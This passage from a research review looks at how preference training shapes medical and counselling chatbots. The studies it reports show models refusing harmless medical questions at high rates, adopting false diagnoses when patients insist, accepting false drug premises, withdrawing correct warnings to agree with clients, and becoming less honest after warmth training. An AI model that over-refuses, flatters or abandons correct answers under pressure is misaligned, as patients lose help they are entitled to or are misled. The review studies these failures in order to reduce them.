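In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) used DPO to discourage these mistakes. They took moments from counselling transcripts when a client argued against changing, and paired a good response to each with a confrontational one. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 142 new moments. The share of Qwen3-8B's responses containing directive phrases such as "you should" or "have you considered" fell from 31.0% to 22.1%. Length barely changed, so shorter responses don't explain the drop. Llama 3.1 8B used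 about as many directive phrases as before, but reflected the client's own words back more often.

The trained models also became worse at keeping the client's goal in view. A model judge compared each version's responses with the untrained model's and chose the one that kept the goal in view better and, separately, the one that showed more respect for the client's position. The table shows how often the judge chose each version of Qwen3-8B, where 50% means no difference.

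| Version | Keeps the goal in view | Respects the client's position |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 45% | 81% |
| SFT on good responses | 35% | 52% |
| DPO against confrontation | 40% | 61% |

In one example, a client says he drinks five or six beers, but over a whole evening. The untrained model points out that this can still be binge drinking. The trained model calls his remark "a good point" and agrees that how he drinks matters more than the total. The trained model's reply is less directive, but it also withdraws a correct health warning.

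DPO reduced attention to the goal in all three models, but improved respect for the client's position in only two. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to preference optimisation, since prompting improved respect much more without significantly reducing attention to the goal. But SFT, which used no rejected responses, scored even lower on attention to the goal, so fine-tuning on these examples may have been enough to cause the decline.

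A higher beta keeps the model closer to its starting point during training. Lowering beta from 0.5 to 0.05 raised the score for respect from 61% to 73% but reduced the score for keeping the goal in view from 40% to 26%.

These scores have a large margin of error. Three people with counselling training rated how well a response kept to the goal, and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, partly because one of them counted pushiness as persistence. When they compared pairs of responses, their majority choice matched the judge's 76% of the time for the goal and 71% for respect.

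Chen and colleagues also found that DPO worked only when the rejected responses were the model's own mistakes. When another model had written deliberately bad responses, the trained model learned to tell good from bad, but its own responses didn't change, because it would never have written such bad ones. This may help explain why Llama's empathy improved so little in the dementia study. Chatbots are rarely rude and cold unless someone asks them to be, so learning to avoid rudeness may not have changed much.

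In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) took the rejected replies from the model itself and got a much bigger effect. Their health coach talked to a simulated client and produced several possible replies at each turn. A model judge labelled every sentence, and eight of its 17 labels marked mistakes, including unsolicited advice, leading questions and arguing for change. A reply was chosen over another only if it was at least as good on all three of the judge's scores and better on at least one. Meanwhile, they used DPO to train the simulated client to become harder to coach.

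| Version of the coach | Sentences with a mistake |
|---|---|
| SFT | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with a coaching prompt | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.5 with the judge's scoring rules in the prompt | 12.5% |
| DPO | 0.3% |

With the hardest simulated client, the SFT coach made mistakes in 39% of its sentences. DPO against a client that never changed cut this to between 1% and 2%, which was most of the total reduction. Training the client to become increasingly difficult as well cut it to below 0.5%. Empathy scores were nearly the same for the DPO coach and the prompted versions of GPT-5.5, so a strong model may need little training to sound empathetic.

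The coach was tested with the same scoring system that had selected its training pairs, so it had been trained to score well on the test. One trained practitioner, who didn't know the judge's choices, largely agreed with them, but no real clients took part. The eight kinds of mistake include reassurance, which is one of the three things EmoLLaMA rewarded in Tsai and Chen's study, so the same comforting sentence could lower a model's score in this study and raise it in theirs.

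Seegmiller and colleagues used a classifier to find how many replies to patients' messages contained each type of content. They didn't directly measure how readily a model tells patients what should happen next, but the share of replies with a medical plan, such as a test or treatment, gives a rough idea.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Untrained models | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
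| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% | 28% |
| Medical plan | 19% | 82% | 26% | 31% |
| What to do if things get worse | 22% | 18% | 2% | 25% |

The untrained models already expressed empathy more often than the clinicians, so training had little to add. They also offered assessments and plans far more often than the clinicians did. SFT brought both down to roughly the clinicians' level, but it nearly eliminated advice about what to do if symptoms got worse. The DPO models, which were trained on pairs that added or removed one type of content at a time, gave this advice slightly more often than the clinicians. A score that rewarded fewer instructions would have favoured the SFT models, even though a patient may badly need an instruction such as "If you're feeling dizzy, please call triage".

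## Whether training reduces harmful and overconfident advice

Preference training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests and to stop agreeing with false claims, but it may also make the model less likely to help with ordinary questions. Overconfidence is harder to fix, because ordinary preference training can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Researchers have tested preference training on harmful medical requests and on false agreement in therapy for autistic children, but they have tested its effect on overconfidence mainly with trivia and other general questions.

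### Refusing harmful requests

Some people ask medical chatbots for help with fraud, breaches of privacy or misinformation about treatments. In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train four small open models to refuse such requests. The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Meditron-8B, a version of Llama with extra training on medical text.

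The prompts came from CARES-18K, a set of more than 18,000 synthetic medical requests sorted into four levels, from harmless to highly harmful. In many of the harmful requests, role play or indirect wording disguises the purpose.

1. The model answers about 8,200 prompts.
2. A judge labels each answer as an acceptance, a cautious response or a refusal.
3. The researchers turn the labels into training data. KTO can use the judged answers as they are. For DPO, the untrained model writes a second answer that behaves differently, and the judge checks that it does.
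4. The model trains with KTO, then with DPO.
5. Whichever of the two resulting versions does better on 1,000 other prompts starts the next round.

The main measure was a safety score from 0 to 1. On a harmful prompt, a refusal earns a full point, and a cautious response earns a full point, half a point or nothing, depending on the level of harm. On a harmless prompt, only a direct answer earns the point.

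The paper's headline result, a safety improvement of up to 42%, comes from Meditron, whose score rose from 0.57 to 0.81 after one round in which it judged its own answers. But the share of harmless prompts it wrongly refused also rose, from 17% to 79%. About 78% of the prompts are harmful, so a model that refused everything would score about 0.78, close to Meditron's 0.81.

To choose between versions, Nghiem and colleagues used a combined score that gave 60% of the weight to safety and 40% to answering harmless prompts. Meditron's combined score fell from 0.67 to 0.57, while the other models' changed less. Safety scores rose from 0.62 to 0.67 for Llama 3B, from 0.63 to 0.71 for Llama 8B, and from 0.56 to 0.60 for Mistral. Mistral's wrong refusals also rose, from 17% to 23%.

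Some of these "refusals" may have been careful answers, because the study counted any cautious response to a harmless prompt as a refusal. The line between harmless and mildly harmful prompts is also unclear. One prompt in the mildly harmful group is about how to encourage patients to consider additional treatments in a way that serves their best interests. Many doctors would consider this an ordinary question.

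### What fewer unsafe answers can cost

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful requests and 9,900 are ordinary questions. The table compares three invented versions of this chatbot. The last two columns give the share of all messages that each version handles correctly, first with this mix and then with the mix in CARES-18K.

| Version | Harmful requests answered | Ordinary questions refused | Correct, 1% harmful | Correct, 78% harmful |
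|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 198 | 98% | 61% |
| Stricter | 20 | 495 | 95% | 83% |
| Strictest | 5 | 2,970 | 70% | 90% |

Moving from the original to the stricter version prevents 30 unsafe answers but adds 297 refusals, or about 10 for each unsafe answer prevented. The next step prevents only 15 more unsafe answers and adds 2,475 refusals, or 165 for each. That could still be worth it if the unsafe answers would help someone kill a patient. But refusals can also do harm, for example when a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed some tablets. The strictest version looks best on a benchmark made up mostly of harmful prompts and worst in ordinary use, so a developer should report the rates of unsafe answers and mistaken refusals separately.

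Safety training doesn't always lead to this many wrong refusals. When Llama 3B judged Meditron's answers instead, Meditron reached a safety score of 0.69 after two rounds, with 19% wrong refusals. That is close to the untrained model's 17%, although the two figures come from different sets of prompts. When Llama 3B judged its own answers, it reached 0.76 after four rounds, with 12% wrong refusals.

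The models differed in how well they could judge their own answers. Nghiem and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's judgments as the standard because they agreed well with the researchers' labels on 200 answers. Llama 3B's judgments of its own answers agreed moderately well with GPT-4o-mini's (kappa 0.59), but agreement was lower for the other three models (kappa 0.29 to 0.37).

Models judging their own responses both undercounted and overcounted wrong refusals. After five rounds, Mistral's wrong refusal rate was 0% by its own judgments and 18% by GPT-4o-mini's. Llama 8B's was 74% by its own judgments and 28% by GPT-4o-mini's. Fine-tuning the judge didn't solve the problem. A version of Llama 3B trained to copy GPT-4o-mini's labels was 86% accurate overall, but by its labels Meditron's wrong refusal rate was 9%, compared with 46% by GPT-4o-mini's. Before using any judge to measure wrong refusals,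 developers should compare its judgments with people's on harmless prompts alone.

Leading commercial models now rarely refuse medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) tested four of them in nine languages, with 400 answers per language. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, mostly in Swahili and Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. *CLINIC* (2025) includes a harder test that uses safe questions with alarming words like "kill" and "overdose", such as one about killing bacteria.

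A model can also decline part of a request and help with the rest. *OR-Bench* (2024), a general test of over-refusal, calls refusal "a false binary" for this reason. If someone asks how to stop an antidepressant tonight, a good reply advises against stopping suddenly, then explains how doctors usually lower the dose and which withdrawal symptoms to watch for. A count of refusals can't distinguish this reply from one that just complies. For harmless instructions, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gives separate scores for full help, help with needless warnings, partial help and refusal.

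### Agreeing with false medical premises

When a question rests on an honest mistake, the patient needs a correction rather than a refusal. For example, if someone asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, an overly compliant model may invent a reason, even though the two are the same drug.

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name. The prompts said that one version had new side effects and asked for a persuasive letter telling people to take the other. The models could match almost all the brand names to their generic names, so they had the knowledge to spot that both versions were the same drug. But GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 wrote the letter every time, and Llama 3 8B did so 94% of the time. Llama 3 70B did best, rejecting 42% of the requests.

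The models rejected many more requests when the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the drug names first. With this prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4 rejected 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. GPT-4o-mini rejected 62%. Llama 3 8B also began to reject most requests, but usually without identifying the mistake. A reminder like this is hard to use because the developer has to know in advance which fact the patient has wrong.

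The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 of these requests, each paired with a good reply from a larger model that had received both hints. This was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not preference training, because the data included no rejected replies. They tested the models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training data.

| Model | Rejected before | Rejected after | Rejected with the right reason after |
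|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 100% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 99% | 70% |

The models also became better at rejecting false distinctions between a writer and their pen name, and their scores on general and medical knowledge tests barely changed. But GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests and Llama with only 12. Half of these requests concerned real drug safety recalls. Chen, Gao and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious fault in a medical chatbot. In all 300 training examples, the right response was to reject the request, so the models may have partly learned to reject anything similar.

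Patients' mistakes are often less obvious than this. Someone might ask, "How many days before my flight should I stop my blood thinner?", wrongly assuming that they should stop it at all. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) tested models on questions from cancer patients that contained false assumptions, and no leading model at the time corrected more than 30% of them. *MedRedFlag* (2026) scores replies separately on whether they address the false assumption and whether they still give the patient what they asked for. Both scores matter because a reply could warn against stopping the blood thinner and then give a number of days anyway.

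False evidence in the prompt can also mislead models. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) altered the medical evidence that models received and found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers.

### How current models respond to pressure

Newer models accept patients' false beliefs less often, but they still accept some. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock et al., 2026) tested how nine models diagnosed 1,391 cases while a simulated patient insisted on a particular diagnosis. The patient repeated the belief over three turns without adding any symptoms, so the medical evidence never changed.

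On average, the models adopted a false diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the false diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one. For close alternatives, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which many people use through free chatbots. Gemma 3 27B accepted an invented disease half the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

The models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations when the patient expressed doubt without suggesting a diagnosis. Reconsidering after an objection can be reasonable, but changing the diagnosis usually did harm when the patient pushed a wrong one. On exam-style cases, pressure towards a close alternative reduced accuracy by 11 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

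Medical training seems to help models keep to their leading diagnosis. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about close alternatives, compared with 79.2% for Gemma. The comparison doesn't show which part of MedGemma's training helped, and the study didn't test preference training separately. Manoranjan and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning modes and used cases written in more clinical language than most patients would use.

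### Preference training against false agreement

The most direct test of preference training is *TD-DPO*, in which Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play the therapist in Chinese therapy conversations with autistic children. If the child says that apples are blue or changes the subject, the therapist should repeat or simplify the question and offer help, rather than praise the answer or follow the new topic.

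To make preference pairs, the researchers had a model reply to a child's mistake, then had GPT-4.1 change as few words as possible to turn a good reply into a sycophantic one or the reverse. An expert removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing. The table shows how many of the models' test replies avoided sycophancy, according to GPT-4.1.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
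|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 34% | 36% |
| SFT on therapy conversations | 61% | 64% | 58% |
| Then SFT on the chosen replies | 67% | 74% | 68% |
| Then DPO on the pairs instead | 79% | 80% | 87% |
| Then TD-DPO on the pairs instead | 88% | 89% | 92% |

An expert's judgments were similar. The last three rows start from the same model and use the same chosen replies, a comparison that most of the medical studies lack. DPO did 6 to 19 points better than extra SFT, so the models probably learned something from the rejected replies that they didn't learn from good examples alone.

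But ordinary DPO also damaged the writing. Qwen's average reply nearly doubled in length, from 10 tokens to 18, and repeated phrases became four times as common. The model had become less likely to produce the token that ends a reply. TD-DPO, the researchers' own method, avoids this by doubling the weight of tokens in the rejected reply that differ from the chosen reply and halving the weight of shared tokens. Its replies averaged 8 tokens and had less repetition than before.

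Closely matched pairs also worked better than looser ones. Removing the instruction to change as little as possible lowered DPO's score on Qwen from 87% to 84% and TD-DPO's from 92% to 88%. This is encouraging for tone training, which needs pairs that differ in only one property, although training on such pairs can make the chosen reply less likely as well as the rejected one.

In every test conversation, the child was wrong or evasive, so a therapist that never praised anyone could have scored well. Lai and colleagues partly addressed this by having three clinicians rate 50 longer conversations with a simulated child, and the TD-DPO model scored best overall. But the rules of this therapy don't transfer directly to medical advice, because a frightened patient who has misunderstood a test result needs both comfort and a correction.

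Balancing the preference pairs between correct and incorrect user opinions is one way to avoid training a model to disagree with everyone. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) made two pairs from each trivia question, one in which the user's opinion was wrong and one in which it was right. A medical set could do the same, with chosen replies that correct a patient who says antibiotics cure colds and agree with one who says ibuprofen can upset the stomach.

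Models should also respond to new evidence but resist insistence. If a patient keeps saying that chest pain is heartburn, the advice shouldn't change, but the model should consider a heart problem more seriously if the patient adds that the pain comes on when climbing stairs. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argue that a single reward score mixes up these two skills. They used a reward with five parts, including one for resisting pressure and another for using the information provided. On a general test, this reduced one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 points.

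Just telling a model not to be sycophantic is less reliable. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), which used moral questions and debates, that instruction made Llama agree with users more and two Claude models disagree more than they would have otherwise. Training a model to be warm can also increase agreement with false beliefs, as the next section explains.

### What it means to be calibrated

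A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about rashes and states its confidence in each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 20 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 points |

The model is overconfident at 90% confidence and calibrated at 60%. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, called the expected calibration error, is 10 points. If the model gave every answer 65% confidence, the gap would be zero, because 130 of the 200 answers are correct, but a patient couldn't tell which answers were more reliable.

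Manoranjan and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and the models rated almost every leading diagnosis 4 or 5. When a patient expressed doubt, MedGemma still abandoned 26.7% of the diagnoses it had rated 5, and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 93.5%. MedGemma abandoned only 1.9% when the patient asked a neutral question instead.

### Why preference training can reward overconfidence

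An annotator who doesn't know the answer may take a firm reply as a sign of expertise. Reward models can have the same bias. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that standard reward models gave higher scores to answers that expressed high confidence.

Preference training can make a model overconfident even when the judges know the right diagnosis. Suppose 100 patients describe the same kind of rash, and 70 have ringworm while 30 have eczema. The model could reply "It's ringworm" or "It's probably ringworm, but it could be eczema." A judge who sees the final diagnosis might choose the firm reply in the 70 ringworm cases and the cautious one in the rest. The cautious reply is the better advice in all 100 cases, because nobody could have known from the description which patients had eczema.

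DPO would magnify this preference. By the formula given earlier, the loss is lowest when the model assigns a 70% probability to the judge choosing the firm reply. This requires a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With a beta of 0.1, the likelihood of the firm reply relative to the cautious one has to rise about 4,800-fold. If the two started out equally likely, the trained model would give the firm diagnosis of ringworm 99.98% of the time. SFT on the same chosen replies would train the model toward 70%.

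*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on the same data with different methods. SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The tasks included trivia, school maths and sorting news stories, but not medicine. For trivia and maths, the rejected replies in the DPO data were blank, so those pairs didn't contrast a correct answer with a plausible mistake.

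Reinforcement learning has a related problem. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0, a model never loses points by guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training with this scoring worsened calibration. Adding a reward for accurate confidence improved calibration and kept accuracy high.

### Rewarding the right amount of confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues reward a model as if it were betting on its own answers. After each answer, the model states a confidence p between 0 and 1. The reward is log(p) if the answer is right and log(1 − p) if it is wrong. Both are negative, so a reward closer to 0 is better. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.7 × log(p) + 0.3 × log(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.7.

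| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |

The model does best by stating 70%, its true chance of being right. Claiming 99% raises its reward slightly when the answer is right but lowers it far more when the answer is wrong.

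The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions. Before training, its expected calibration error was 35 points, and it got 63% of the questions right. They fixed each answer before training the model's confidence, so it couldn't improve its reward by changing its answers. They also tested the model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions it hadn't trained on, and reported that the better calibration carried over to new tasks. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same betting reward to train a model that makes diagnoses.

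This reward is easy to calculate for exam questions, which have a known answer, but advice to patients often has none, and few patients want a percentage after every sentence. Preference pairs may suit advice better because they can compare ordinary phrases such as "probably" and "almost certainly". LACIE, a method that Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe, uses DPO in this way. A second model plays a listener, and the preferred answers are worded so that the listener trusts them if they are right and doubts them if they are wrong. LACIE's tests used trivia, not medical advice.

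Preference pairs that teach calibration should differ only in confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) builds pairs that make the same claims with different levels of confidence, because differences in content would otherwise outweigh differences in calibration. For a rash, a developer could pair "It's probably ringworm" with "It's definitely ringworm". The preferred reply should depend on how often the diagnosis is right across many similar cases, not on what one patient turned out to have. Other pairs should prefer the firmer reply, such as "Honey is unsafe for a baby" over "Honey is probably unsafe for a baby", or the model may learn to say "probably" about everything.

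### Useful uncertainty and stock disclaimers

Suppose someone writes that a mole has grown and darkened over three months. A model might reply, "I'm an AI, not a doctor, and this isn't medical advice." Or it might reply, "Many moles that change are harmless, but nobody can rule out skin cancer from a description. See a doctor soon so they can examine it." Both replies include a caveat, but only the second explains what is uncertain and how to find out more. The first would fit any medical question, so it doesn't help the patient decide how worried to be about this mole.

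Stock disclaimers have become rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model wasn't a medical professional or couldn't replace one, not advice to see a doctor.

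| Year of release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines. The decline was also uneven. Gemini 1.5 Flash, released in 2024, included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. By 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none. The researchers tested the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so they may have missed warnings shown in the consumer apps.

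The study didn't establish why disclaimers declined. Preference training may have contributed, since annotators could easily mark down a reply for repeating the same warning, but the study didn't test this. In a separate test on medical images, models that diagnosed more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers.

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimer matters more than including one. Across all the models, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medicines, where a mistake can do immediate harm. The study didn't count advice to see a doctor or measure hedging, so a fall in disclaimers doesn't by itself mean that the answers became more overconfident.

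A developer can train a model to name specific doubts by using preference pairs in which the chosen reply does so and the rejected reply has a stock disclaimer. Some pairs should use questions whose answers are not in doubt. If a patient asks whether paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, the chosen reply is just "Yes."

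## Whether warmth costs accuracy

Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, including on medical questions, but researchers disagree about whether the warmth itself causes the errors. The two main studies reached opposite conclusions using conversations from the same public collection. Both relied mostly on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and neither tested direct preference optimisation (DPO) on advice to patients, so their results apply only indirectly to preference training.

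### The case against warmth

The strongest evidence comes from a study by Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, published in *Nature* in April 2026. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. The sample was balanced across factual questions, requests for advice, creative writing, technical help, refusals and everything else. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each of ChatGPT's replies as if the user's "closest and most supportive friend" had written it, adding empathy and reassurance but leaving every fact unchanged, and they checked 50 of the rewrites by hand.

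The researchers trained five models on the rewrites: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. Warmth rose quickly during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters agreed that the trained models sounded warmer.

The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, medical exam questions and conspiracy theories. For the medical questions, the researchers replaced exam phrasing such as "A 15-year-old boy presents with" with "My brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

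| Test | Rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

Training models to be warmer raised their error rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test. In one example, a user asked the warm version of GPT-4o to name the deadliest war in which the United States took no part. It named the Second World War, then added that the US had played a significant role in it.

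The researchers also added a sentence about the user's mood or situation, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap was 5.24 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The gap was already about 7 points without the false belief, so extra sycophancy accounts for only about 4.

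The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost through warmth training, averaged over the four tests, according to the 2025 version of the study.

| Model | Question alone | With sadness | With sadness and a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0 | 13 | 15 |
| Mistral Small | 15 | 9 | 14 |
| Qwen 32B | 10 | 21 | 28 |
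| Llama 70B | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 2 | 7 |

Sadness widened the gap for the two Llama models and Qwen but narrowed it for Mistral and GPT-4o, so a developer would have to test whether a particular warm model does worst with sad patients.

Part of the medical result for the Llama models may come from the scoring, which left out replies in which a model declined to answer. The original Llama 70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts, while the warm version declined 50. For Llama 8B, the figures were 708 and 56. If the originals tended to decline the hardest questions, the warm models were scored on a harder set of questions. This can't explain the results for the other three models, which declined fewer than 1% of medical prompts before and after training.

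### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks.

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Only Llama 8B did notably worse, losing 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the training hadn't simply wiped out their knowledge or safeguards. A developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed the problem.

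Reply length was another possible cause. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and the originals 877. The grader accepted a reply if any part of it was correct, so a longer reply had more chances to include the right answer. Adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The most important check was training Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on a "cold" version of the same conversations, in which GPT-4o had rewritten the warm replies to be direct, concise and unemotional. Across all conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and they were always below the warm models'. The 2025 version gives these accuracy figures for questions with no added emotion or belief.

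| Model | Original | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 78% | 74% | 85% |
| Qwen 32B | 83% | 73% | 81% |

The cold-training results show that fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't always do as much damage as warm training did. But cold text isn't a neutral baseline. Llama 70B gained about 7 points from cold training, perhaps because the replies were more direct. Warmth reduced its accuracy by more than the 5 points it lost if neutral text would also have helped it, and by less if neutral text would have hurt it. The warm and cold versions of GPT-4o are also harder to compare, because its cold training was unstable and needed a lower learning rate.

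Finally, the researchers skipped the training and asked for warmth in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so damage from training can't explain these falls. The effect was inconsistent, however. On questions with nothing added, the warm prompt raised Llama 70B's accuracy from 78% to 83%.

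### The case for blaming the training data

The Oxford study did not train a model on the original replies with their tone unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They rebuilt the dataset from 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and made three versions. The first kept ChatGPT's replies as they were, and the second made every reply warm, using the Oxford instructions. In the third, which they call adaptive, the tone depended on the question: direct for facts, maths and code, firm when the user was mistaken, professional for medicine, law and safety, and warm for personal troubles.

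They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on each version and ran 11 tests, two of them medical. MedQA uses multiple-choice exam questions. For Medical-o1, the model writes a reasoned answer in its own words, and GPT-4o compares it with a reference answer. The table shows accuracy.

| Model and test | Before training | Unchanged replies | Warm replies | Adaptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
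| Llama 3.1, MedQA | 59% | 57% | 56% | 61% |
| Qwen3, MedQA | 66% | 63% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MedQA | 68% | 58% | 59% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1, Medical-o1 | 43% | 42% | 41% | 43% |
| Qwen3, Medical-o1 | 49% | 37% | 35% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Medical-o1 | 47% | 37% | 37% | 36% |

Warm replies never scored more than 2 points below unchanged ones. With 500 to 700 questions per test, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Most of the drop in accuracy for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 occurred regardless of tone.

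Results outside medicine were less consistent. Fine-tuning on unchanged replies cut Llama's maths accuracy from 39% to 25%, while fine-tuning on warm ones raised it to 41%. On trivia, the warm version scored 4 points lower than the unchanged one for Llama and Qwen3, but 9 points higher for DeepSeek-R1.

Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the training data and the tests. ShareGPT contains long, multi-turn conversations, while the tests mostly ask one self-contained question. A model that becomes better at continuing such conversations may become worse at answering exam questions, regardless of how friendly its replies are.

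The sycophancy test didn't really retest the Oxford finding about false beliefs. In it, the models give opinions on philosophy, politics and language research after reading a description of a user who holds a particular view. The three models sided with the user more than 93% of the time even before training, so warmth could raise that rate only slightly.

### Matching the data to the task

To reduce the mismatch, Shi and colleagues built a smaller set of 4,803 examples from datasets that resemble the tests. In the adaptive version, each subject had its own tone.

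| Tone | Share of examples | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 40% | Maths, logic, law |
| Professional | 29% | Medicine, safety |
| Warm | 17% | Mental health |
| Firm | 15% | Users' mistakes and pressure to agree |

They made another version of the same examples in which every reply was warm. Both versions did much less damage than the ShareGPT conversations. DeepSeek-R1, which had lost about 10 points on each medical test, lost at most 4 with these versions. The professional tone had no clear advantage for medical accuracy. On MedQA, the model trained only on warm replies beat the adaptive one by 2 to 4 points in all three cases.

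But a thousand of the examples were medical questions of the same kinds as those in the tests, so training on them may have offset some of the harm from warmth. The researchers also didn't make a version with a neutral tone throughout for comparison. The experiment shows that suitable data can limit the losses, but not that warmth itself doesn't reduce accuracy.

One result from this experiment, on the MASK test, counts against uniform warmth. MASK pressures a model to argue for something false and checks whether its reply contradicts the answers it gives without that pressure. The test has only 125 questions.

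| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50% honest | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 | 31% honest | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% honest | 55% | 62% |

The warm version was the least honest every time. GPT-4o wrote the replies to the same questions for both versions, so the difference in tone probably caused much of the gap in honesty.

Shi and colleagues also ran one reinforcement learning experiment, the closest either study came to preference training. Qwen2.5 7B wrote replies to people describing emotional situations, and a model judge scored them mainly on empathy, with smaller adjustments for length and general quality. On counselling questions, the trained model's empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its accuracy on trivia fell from 35% to 29%, and its honesty on MASK from 26% to 20%. Its medical accuracy barely changed, rising from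 61% to 63% on MedQA and falling from 36% to 35% on Medical-o1.

The judge gave some credit for accuracy, but it had no reference answers to check against. This was also a single run, with no comparison model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for something other than empathy. The drops could therefore come from the empathy reward or from the narrow range of training conversations.

### Medical questions with emotion added

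Patients often mix a factual question with how they feel. Shi and colleagues built a test for this, EMOFACT, from 1,664 questions. They made eight variants of each question by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after it, without changing the question itself.

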